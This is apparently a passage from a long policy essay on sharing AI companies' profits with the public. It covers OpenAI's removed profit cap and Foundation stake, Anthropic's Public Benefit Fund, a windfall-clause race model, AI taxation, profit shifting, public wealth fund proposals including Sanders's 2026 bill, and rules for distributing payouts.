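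OpenAI eventually removed the cap. In 2023, the press reported that OpenAI would let it rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times the investment to about 620 times after ten years. In May 2025, Sam Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong AI companies. The restructuring that October replaced investors' capped interests with uncapped ordinary shares. In exchange, the nonprofit received its 26% stake and a warrant (a right to receive more shares later).

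Altman's reasoning is only partly persuasive. If competition keeps returns below the cap, the cap costs investors nothing, so removing it matters only if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable. But investors pay for a small chance of a huge return, so a company that rules that out will raise less money today.

Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps let investors take out $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. If the business paid out $800 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the caps and $208 billion from a 26% stake. If the business paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $4 trillion under the caps and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit if the total payout is about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up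 most of what it would have received if OpenAI were extremely successful, the case that matters most to people worried about concentrated wealth, in return for much more if OpenAI is only ordinarily successful.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Its shares gain value whenever the company does, and nobody has to agree on how to measure profit.

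The Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The new investors received about 14% of the company, which would have reduced the Foundation's 26% to roughly 22% if nothing else changed. At the $1.25 trillion valuation in the funding round under way in November, 22% would be worth about $275 billion, about twice the value of the original stake, though that round would dilute it a little more. Dilution does more harm if the company sells shares at a low price or gives many to staff.

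The warrant gives the Foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price would have to grow about 16.6% a year until late 2040, and the company would then be worth at least $5 trillion. The warrant restores some of the claim on extreme success that the nonprofit lost when OpenAI removed the cap. But *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the terms, didn't state how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't work out how much of that claim it restores.

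### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund received 846,840,960 shares, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at just under 5% of the fully diluted total. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83 a share and $103 billion at the record price of 3 December.

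Anthropic's board may also add up to another 2% of the shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* stresses that these additions are discretionary, and noted in October that Anthropic hadn't explained the starting value, the method for calculating the milestones or whether the fund's stake had a ceiling. The starting point is the offering price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The first milestone is therefore about $124.50 a share, less than 2% above the record share price, so the board may soon have to decide whether to add shares.

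The later milestones depend on whether each 50% increase is calculated from the previous milestone (compound) or from the original value (additive). The table assumes a starting value of $1.5 trillion, close to Anthropic's fully diluted value at the offering price, and a rise to $4.5 trillion.

| Reading | Milestones reached | Fund's share | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board adds nothing | Not applicable | 5% | $225 billion |
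| Compounding steps | $2.25 trillion and $3.375 trillion | 9% | $405 billion |
| Additive steps | $2.25, $3, $3.75 and $4.5 trillion | 13% | $585 billion |

The terms fit the compounding reading better. According to Mint's summary of the prospectus, the board can add shares with "each successive 50% rise in share price". The October announcement offered 2% for every 50% increase above a baseline, which fits either reading. The fund would need ten top-ups to reach 25% of the company. Anthropic's value would have to rise sixfold, to $9 trillion, if the steps are additive, or about 58-fold, to $86 trillion, if they compound. Since the board can decline every top-up, no one can count on the fund holding more than 5%, and that share would shrink if Anthropic issued more stock.

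The top-ups would cost other shareholders little relative to their gains. At the first milestone, the company's value would have risen by $750 billion, and a 2% stake would be worth $45 billion, or 6% of that gain.

Anthropic made this commitment late, when it was already worth more than $1 trillion, so a company can sometimes still make such a promise after it has become expensive. Political pressure may partly explain the commitment. The National reported the announcement alongside a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Shareholders may also have accepted giving up 5% because the other 95% was about to make them very rich.

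### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Separately from the fund, the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September 2026. At the offering price, 80% of those shares would be worth about $113 billion, considerably more than the fund. But Mint describes the pledges as non-binding, so a founder could give away nothing without facing a lawsuit, though it would be embarrassing.

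About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a donation matching program, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff donate and one for each share that newer staff donate. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for the match. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion, depending on the share price when the donations happen.

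Anthropic says roughly 20% of the company is dedicated to the public good, counting the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee program. The fund makes up only about a quarter of that. The rest depends largely on what several thousand individuals do with their own money.

In response to Anthropic, Elon Musk recommended that it give the shares directly to the public. He then promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America", a pledge The National valued at about $10.7 billion. He gave no further details, and children in other countries would get nothing.

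### Whether sharing the prize makes a race safer

A pledge might also affect how carefully companies build AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this by adding a windfall clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race.

In the model, each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the value of the technology for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much the companies hate losing to each other. At 0, a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

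When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up. A company with a big lead can afford to be careful, while strong enmity pushes it to cut corners. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that every company promises to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. Losing becomes less painful, because some of the money goes to causes that the loser may care about. Let d measure how bad the companies consider those donations, on the same scale as enmity. The clause then multiplies enmity by

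(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

The next table uses the same lead and enmity and sets d at 0.2, which means the companies value money given to the causes nearly as much as money they keep. A payoff of 1 is the value of winning the whole prize with no risk of disaster.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
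| 10% | 73% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Even the winner does better by giving most of the prize away, because keeping all of it is worth little if a disaster will probably destroy it. But this result depends on which causes receive the donations. If the companies dislike the donations as much as a rival's victory (d = 0.8), a 50% pledge lowers the chance of disaster only to 70% and cuts the winner's payoff from 0.25 to 0.18, so a company that knew it was ahead would refuse to sign.

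The size of the pledge matters at least as much. The pledge in the 10% row hardly changes the danger, and it is about what O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule would require from a company earning 2% of gross world product. Bova and colleagues suggest that companies might accept very large pledges, even of the whole windfall, as long as they consider a windfall unlikely.

They found that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and more often when the race is more dangerous. If the companies sign before a clear leader emerges, there is often a clause that removes the risk of disaster altogether and raises every company's expected payoff. The range of clauses worth joining was often wider when companies signed late, after everyone had learned who was ahead, so companies that had signed early would rarely want to withdraw.

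This is compatible with the argument that a promise gets more expensive with time, because the leader in the model gets a safer race in return for its pledge. A leader that believes its system is already safe gets no such benefit, so for that company the pledge is only a cost.

The model also assumes that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster, that safety always slows a company down, that one company wins and that the winner pays what it promised. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This stops a company from gaining by staying out while its rivals pay, but it also lets any company, in any country, block the arrangement. The result doesn't apply to a fund that one company sets up alone, as Anthropic did, because the other companies' prizes stay the same size.

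### How these promises could fail

A company might refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making the recipient organization a party to the contract, so that it could sue, and writing the terms clearly enough for a court to enforce. That should work against an ordinary company, but Bova and colleagues point out that a company with windfall profits may become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings. Transferring shares at the start is safer, since the recipient doesn't have to ask for them later. OpenAI's Foundation already holds its shares. Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary of Anthropic, so the shares haven't yet left the company, and nobody has a contractual right to the top-ups.

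A company could also arrange its accounts so that the profits appear somewhere else. O'Keefe and colleagues have sensible answers to the obvious tricks:

- **Moving profits to a subsidiary.** The contract can count the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earns them.
- **Paying shareholders first.** American companies can pay dividends only out of what remains after their liabilities, which would include a binding pledge.
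- **Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed.** The sale price would itself count as profit. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and shareholders would keep a third of that after the clause, selling it for $2 trillion would leave them with about $667 billion instead of $1 trillion.

Other ways of avoiding the pledge are harder to block. A company can keep spending its profits on chips, or its best researchers can leave and found a competitor that has signed nothing, much as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Accounting charges can also turn a profit into a loss without any trickery, and Anthropic's charge on its convertible notes was $94.3 billion in 2026. Basing the pledge on the company's market value would avoid this accounting problem, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

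A pledge of shares can be diluted. In the forum discussion of the windfall clause, a former equity analyst writing as Larks noted that if the pledge covered only the shares that existed when a company signed, a start-up could sell new shares over several rounds until the pledged ones were about 1% of the company. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably for the company to create a special class of shares at signing, when they would be worth very little, and place them in a trust.

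Renegotiation has the clearest precedent. OpenAI removed its cap after six years, before it ever had to pay anything. This weakens O'Keefe's argument, made in the same discussion, that a company's policy is easier to make permanent than a law. The body entitled to the excess agreed to the change, so requiring the recipient's consent is not enough if the same people sit on both sides. An outside official with a real veto would be a stronger protection. Bova and colleagues found that companies rarely want to withdraw, which is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's directors evidently thought they had more to gain from easier fundraising.

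Larks' main objection was that the clause would discourage investment. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% tax and a 50% pledge, and few investors would fund it. Paying in shares instead of cash wouldn't help, because investors care about their share of future profits. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this. The 50% rate applies only to a company earning more than a tenth of gross world product. At the clause's 20% rate, the same project would return 11%.

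If investors prefer companies that haven't signed, the most conscientious developers could fall behind. If all the competitors signed together, none would have that disadvantage. Agreements between competitors can attract scrutiny from antitrust regulators, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint efforts at social responsibility can add value without harming competition.

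A share fund also gives charities a reason to want faster growth. Anthropic says an advantage of the fund is that it can receive a larger part of the company as the company grows. But a safety delay that lowered the share price by 10% on 3 December would also have cost the fund about $10 billion, and people counting on that money might oppose the delay. OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions partly addresses this, since the Foundation's losses on its shares shouldn't count as a reason to release a model.

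Voluntary pledges could also weaken the case for taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues support public solutions, but they also suggest that a windfall clause could make governments less likely to tax its signatories heavily. The public could then lose more in tax revenue than it gains from the clause. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a company with $2.56 trillion in profits would owe about $538 billion, twice what the clause would collect. However, the clause's money could go to people in any country.

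## Collecting a public share through taxes or state ownership

A government can tax AI companies, their owners or their customers every year, or take shares in the companies and collect what those shares earn. Neither approach depends on companies volunteering. Every government already has a tax office, but rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, which may shrink just as more people need help. Shares gain value when the companies do well, but they make the government part owner of businesses it has to regulate.

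### What governments can tax as wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise from wages as machines take over production. As a share of national output, it is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor earns 60% of income, the maximum is 46% of output. If labor earns 10%, the maximum is 9.5%. American governments now collect about 25% of output in taxes of every kind, and once labor's share fell below about 29%, no tax rate on wages could raise that much. The economy might be much bigger by then, though. If output had tripled, 9.5% of it would still exceed today's total tax revenue.

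The main replacement Korinek and Lockwood propose is a tax on consumption, such as a sales tax or value-added tax. A 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on the wealth people already own, because either way somebody with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods. It therefore reaches a shareholder who has never earned a wage. It also doesn't discourage saving, since someone who waits a year to spend pays the same rate. If the government returns the revenue to everyone in equal amounts, the tax also redistributes a good deal from big spenders to small ones.

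The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its other taxes. At rates like that, more people hide their sales or do things for themselves that they would otherwise buy. The tax also doesn't apply to whatever the rich don't spend. An owner who makes $10 billion in a year and spends $50 million would pay $12.5 million at a 25% rate, and could use the rest of the income to buy more companies.

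Taxing profits reaches that owner sooner. Economists separate the normal return, the minimum investors need to fund a project, from anything above it, which they call rent. A tax that falls only on rent doesn't discourage investment. One such tax is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers under a 25% cash-flow tax. The deduction saves it $25, so its own outlay is $75. If the servers bring in $108 the next year, the company pays $27 in tax and keeps $81, the same 8% return it would have made without the tax. If they bring in $150, the government collects $37.50 in return for the $25 it gave up. In effect, the government funds a quarter of the project and receives a quarter of what it brings in.

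Under a cash-flow tax, the government shares a company's losses as well as its profits. On OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, a 25% tax would have required the Treasury to send the company about $2.7 billion, which would be hard to explain to voters. Rent is also difficult to recognize. If nine in ten AI start-ups fail, investors have reason to fund all ten only if the tenth makes a huge profit, and a tax office that looked only at the survivor would count all of its profit as rent.

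The existing 21% American tax on company profits postpones the refund instead. A company can use past losses to offset up to 80% of its taxable income in later years, so a developer that has lost $100 billion could be very profitable for a while before it paid the full rate.

Governments can also tax the normal return on capital, for example through a tax on dividends and capital gains. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, such a tax discourages people from building machines, as Albrecht worries, and a government could replace it with a consumption tax without making anyone worse off. But their proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that the government can raise consumption taxes as high as necessary. Where evasion limits the consumption tax, they conclude that some tax on capital is worthwhile even though it discourages building machines. They would tax land, radio spectrum and satellite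 orbits more heavily than machines, because taxing them doesn't reduce their supply.

Many newer proposals would tax AI itself. A compute tax falls on the chips or data centers that run it. Data centers are hard to hide, but the tax makes them more expensive to build, so Korinek and Lockwood would keep it in reserve. A token tax falls on AI models' output, which developers bill by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. *Position* (2026) supports token taxes, asks technical researchers to prioritize them, and outlines a three-stage audit to enforce them. Korinek and Lockwood would charge the tax only to final customers. If a drug company also had to pay it on AI used for research, medicines would cost more and the company would have a reason to use a worse research method.

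A token tax has the advantage that even a country with no AI developers could collect it from its residents. But a fixed amount per token would be a mistake, because a tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 and doubles a price of $1, and because developers can change how much text a token covers. A percentage of the bill avoids both problems, though it collects nothing from people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

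Robot taxes are even harder to write into law. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, cites skeptics who consider them difficult to define, administer and justify. A tax on any machine that replaces labor, for example, would cover dishwashers. The better argument for these taxes is their effect on incentives rather than the revenue they raise. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have proposed taxing machines that replace workers so that inventors concentrate on tools that make workers more productive, though this stops helping once labor has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon.

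In the most extreme case that Korinek and Lockwood consider, AI systems own the capital and turn nearly everything they produce into more machines, leaving little human spending to tax. The government then has to tax the machines directly and decide how much it can take each year without stunting their growth. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at about 4% a year. If the AI systems' capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed, a 4% tax reduces that growth to about 15%. Under a different assumption about how readily people trade consumption now for consumption later, the best tax rate is about 11%, and growth falls to 7%.

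### How profits move abroad

A country can tax only the profits a company reports there, and an AI developer can move its profits easily because a trained model is a file that any subsidiary can own. Suppose an American developer makes $10 billion in profit from customers in a country with a 25% tax. If it transfers the model to a subsidiary in a country with no profit tax, and that subsidiary charges it a license fee of $9 billion, its tax bill in the customers' country falls from $2.5 billion to $250 million. Tax offices require such fees to match what unrelated companies would pay, but nobody sells licenses to a comparable frontier model, so there is no market price to check the fee against. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinationals shifted to tax havens about 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries in 2015.

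In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. In the example, this tax allows governments to collect up to $1.35 billion on the subsidiary's $9 billion. The country that hosts the subsidiary has the first claim, followed by the parent company's home country and then the other countries where the group operates. A tax haven therefore has a reason to collect the money itself, since another government will take it otherwise.

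Congress never adopted these rules, and Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025. On 5 January 2026, the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that runs the scheme, published a compromise that exempts corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third claims. Their subsidiaries still owe the tax in countries that collect it themselves, such as Ireland and Singapore. Elsewhere they face only America's own tax on foreign profits, which starts at about 12.6% and lets a company average high taxes in one country against low taxes in another. The global minimum tax is in force but is weakest for the American companies that account for most of AI's market value.

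A country can also tax a company's local sales, wherever the company books its profits. Britain and France tax large digital companies this way. Canada planned to do the same but dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Owning shares in the parent company avoids much of this. A 5% shareholder owns 5% of the whole group, including the subsidiary that collects the license fees.

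### How a public wealth fund works

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns finance public spending or payments to citizens. Norway's is the largest, at about $2 trillion. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns part of many oil fields and puts the net revenue into the fund. The central bank invests it entirely outside Norway, in thousands of companies, and may not buy more than 10% of any one. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation, so that the capital lasts.

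Norway shields the fund from politics by dividing responsibility for it. The finance ministry and parliament set the strategy, and the central bank picks the investments. The public can look up every holding. Politicians can still change the rules, as in November 2025, when parliament suspended ethics-based share sales after the finance minister warned that the existing guidelines could force the fund out of the largest technology companies.

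Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in a permanent fund. Legislators can't spend the principal without voters' approval, but they can spend the earnings. The same earnings pay for the annual dividend to residents, so its size depends on how much legislators leave for it. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

A fund of AI shares would differ from Norway's and Alaska's funds. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that those funds saved revenue from resources the state already owned or controlled. An AI company's shares, by contrast, belong to its founders, staff and investors. Senator Bernie Sanders counters that the public has a claim because developers built their models from humanity's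 books, songs, code and conversations. That is a decent argument for some payment, but it doesn't explain why the public's share should be half, or why Americans should get all of it when people around the world produced that material.

Oil also brings in cash from the start, while shares in a company that pays no dividends produce cash only when the fund sells some. And an oil fund spreads its risk by turning one unreliable source of income into shares in thousands of businesses, whereas an AI fund would begin with all its money in one industry.

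Korinek and Lockwood give a reason to accept that concentration. If AI disappoints, the shares won't be worth much, but people will still earn wages that the government can tax. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should soar as wages and the taxes on them collapse. AI shares therefore help insure a country that depends on wages against losing them, and a fund that sold them all to diversify would give up part of that insurance.

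### The American proposals of 2026

The precedent dates from August 2025, when the Trump administration converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into 9.9% of its shares. The government paid $20.47 a share, or $8.9 billion in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reported that the shares were worth $61 billion at their peak and about $41 billion in October 2026. By then the government had announced 43 deals involving shares or the right to acquire them.

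OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in AI developers and other businesses that use AI, and policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to finance it, according to Thubron (2026), *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* called the mechanisms vague and noted that the paper also proposed higher taxes on capital gains. OpenAI itself described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it awarded grants to 14 independent projects to develop such ideas, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

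In early June, Trump told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that he said the public could "essentially become a partner" and that Sam Altman had first raised the idea in 2025. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payouts. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but no formal fund exists.

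Sanders introduced the most detailed of the proposals, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, chips, large models or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would be worth half as much. Companies that also do things other than AI, such as Google and Meta, would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

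A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders and could dismiss them only for cause. No more than four could come from one party. Members couldn't own shares in AI companies and would have to publish their votes every quarter. The directors they put on company boards could favor workers, public safety or the environment even at shareholders' expense.

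The bill would take half of every class of share, apparently including the special shares that let the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust appoint directors. The Treasury would then have as many votes on those appointments as the Foundation and the Trust do. It would also get half of what the Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund now own. Those two bodies can spend money in any country, while the new fund would pay for checks and services in the United States.

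The Senate sent the bill to its finance committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action since. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although the general idea has supporters in both parties. Unless enacted, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

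The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI was discussing a much smaller transfer to the government, 5% of its shares. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reported that the proposal involved similar stakes from other American developers and a fund modeled on Alaska's. The talks were at an early stage, and it wasn't clear whether any other company supported the idea. In October, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the companies still hadn't resolved key questions about how their wealth-sharing plans would work.

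Anthropic was reportedly not part of those talks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, leans toward taxes. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after Trump's executive order of 2 June, proposes starting with wage insurance and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he expects many people will need long-term income support, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give each person their own investments. He doesn't name a rate for any of these taxes. Anthropic later put 5% of its shares into its own fund instead of giving them to the government.

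### What the payments would come to

The table shows what each holding could pay if a fund spent 4% of its value a year and divided the money equally among 340 million residents. Four percent is a common estimate of how much a fund can spend each year without shrinking over time.

| Holding | Value | 4% a year | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |
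| 5% of OpenAI, at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic, at late 2026 values | $142.5 billion | $5.7 billion | $17 |
| The government's Intel shares, October 2026 | $41 billion | $1.6 billion | $5 |
| Sanders's fund, at his estimate | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |

A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about the price of a sandwich each year. At a 4% draw, Sanders's proposed fund would pay a family of four about $3,300 a year, which would help a poor household considerably but come nowhere near replacing a salary. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises more than $1,000 a person because the bill allows a 5% draw. Paying every American $12,000 a year at a 4% draw would require a fund of about $102 trillion, roughly 80%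 of the world's annual output.

Even the $820 figure depends on somebody being able to turn the shares into cash. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has steady profits from which to pay dividends. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which supports a levy paid in shares, suggests that the fund could regularly sell some shares, or borrow against them, and still have plenty of influence. The fund would indeed keep its influence if it sold 5% of its holding every year, because it would still own about 30% of each company after ten years. But it would have to find buyers for around $350 billion of AI shares in the first year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in its record public offering, and sales on that scale would probably push prices down.

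### Owning a company and regulating it

DeHaven objects that a government can't neutrally regulate a company it partly owns. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raised the same problem about safety, since a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decision on whether to hold back one of the company's models. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion. Under Sanders's plan, the fund would lose $700 billion if a delay caused a 10% fall across the industry, and the officials who ordered it would have to defend smaller checks to every household.

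Taxes create a similar conflict of interest, which critics of state ownership tend to overlook. If a developer makes $100 in taxable profit, the federal government already collects $21 in tax, while a 5% shareholder is entitled to about $4 of the remaining $79. Ownership is worse mainly in two ways. Share prices react to a regulator's decision within minutes, while tax receipts take months. Also, a tax applies to every company, whereas a government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain by treating Anthropic more harshly. Taking the same percentage stake in every developer, as OpenAI suggested, would deal with the second problem.

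A regulator can also use its powers to obtain shares. News of the 5% talks came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. AMD and Nvidia had already agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licenses. A company in that position might call its gift voluntary, but it would have good reason to hope for lighter regulation in return. The Decoder suggested that a stake could shield OpenAI from later regulation and give the administration influence over the industry without going through Congress.

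Citizens who receive part of their income from AI profits might also come to want those profits to be high, even when they result from overcharging. Most of these citizens would lose more from the overcharging than they gained. If developers used their market power to overcharge American customers by $100 billion, a public fund with 5% of the shares would recover at most $5 billion. A fund with 50% would recover at most $50 billion, so Americans would still lose overall. But if most of the customers were abroad, Americans with half the shares would gain more than they lost, and their government would have little reason to object.

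### Investment, legal authority and falling prices

Korinek and Lockwood consider a surprise levy on existing capital less damaging than an annual tax on its returns, because the levy can't discourage investment that has already been made. But they call it impractical because it resembles expropriation and investors would expect the government to do it again.

Sanders's levy would do more harm to investment than that, because part of it would recur, although he describes it as a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued shares later, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose private investors put $10 billion into new shares to fund a data center. They supply all the money, but the fund gets half the data center's value, so the data center has to be worth $20 billion for private shareholders to break even. Developers would probably borrow instead, which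 avoids this penalty but leaves them more likely to fail in a bad year. The levy also applies in full once a company crosses the threshold, so a start-up with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, but with $201 million it would owe half the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* adds that the bill overrides company bylaws, so neither directors nor shareholders could vote against the new shares.

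The government's legal authority is doubtful for both kinds of stake. Congress had already approved the grants that the administration converted into Intel stock, but OpenAI has no such grants to exchange. The Financial Times' sources thought a deal might require an act of Congress, and DeHaven says that a president can't create a national wealth fund by executive order. Mint reports that analysts consider the authority for many of the existing deals untested. A compulsory levy would end up in court even if Congress passed it. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, and in *Moore v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress may tax what people own rather than their income. Shareholders could also argue that the government had taken their property without compensation.

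Share prices may fall, too. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, unlike a state that bought them with borrowed money, but people who had come to rely on $820 a year would receive $410 if the shares halved in value. The Intel stake lost about $20 billion within weeks of its peak, and OpenAI settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion after seeking $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A government with a large holding would also be tempted to rescue a failing developer, as The Decoder warns. The bill forbids the fund to pay for a rescue, but Congress could still use other money.

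### Shares without votes

Several designs would let the public collect money from the companies without running them. The government could take non-voting shares, like those that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, or promise to vote with the directors, as it did at Intel. It could also cap its holding at 10% of any company, as Norway's fund does, and hire a manager who isn't allowed to discuss the investments with regulators. A passive owner would need contractual protection against dilution, because it couldn't vote against a large issue of new shares to others.

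If the government gives up the voting rights on its shares, officials will find it harder to make a company serve their friends or their politics. The government would still lose money whenever a regulator delayed a model, so the law would also have to bar the regulator from considering the fund's returns.

Sanders wants voting shares largely so that the public can slow AI down, which non-voting shares wouldn't allow. But Congress could give a regulator the power to stop a release without the government owning any part of the company, and the regulator would keep its full authority when the fund sold shares to pay out checks. The best argument for voting shares is that a director sees a company's plans long before a regulator does.

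The government could also avoid becoming a shareholder by giving the shares to individuals. Axios mentions "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, as one possible way to do this, and Amodei's capital accounts would work similarly. A later president couldn't easily take the shares back or use them to put pressure on a company. But if people could sell their shares, those who most needed cash would sell first, and the shares would end up back with people who could afford to keep them.

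## Choosing who receives the money and who controls the fund

A fund that holds AI shares helps nobody until someone writes its payout rule, which sets how much the fund spends each year, on whom and in what form. The fund could use the same money to send every citizen a small check or to give a few people enough to live on.

### Paying everyone or paying people who lost work

Suppose a fund has $10 billion to pay out this year. An equal payment to each of 340 million Americans would be about $29. If 1 million people had lost their jobs to AI and the fund paid only them, each would get $10,000.

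But the fund would first have to identify the people who lost work to AI. Suppose 20 million Americans lose a job during the year, which is close to the usual number of layoffs and dismissals, and all of them apply. Suppose also that 1 million of them lost work to AI. The fund's assessors correctly approve 80% of that group and wrongly approve 10% of the other 19 million.

| | Equal payment | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
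|---|---|---|---|
| People paid | 340 million | 1 million | 2.7 million |
| Payment per person | $29 | $10,000 | $3,700 |
| Share of the money that reaches displaced workers | 0.3% | 100% | 30% |
| Displaced workers who get nothing | None | None | 200,000 |

With the imperfect test, about 70% of the people paid lost their jobs for some other reason, because even a small error rate among 19 million people produces more wrong approvals than there are genuine cases. Checking claims at $100 each would also use up $2 billion and cut the payment from $3,700 to about $3,000. Even so, an approved displaced worker would get about 100 times as much as under equal payments. If the aim is to compensate people for losing work, a fairly bad test still does better than equal payments when money is this limited.

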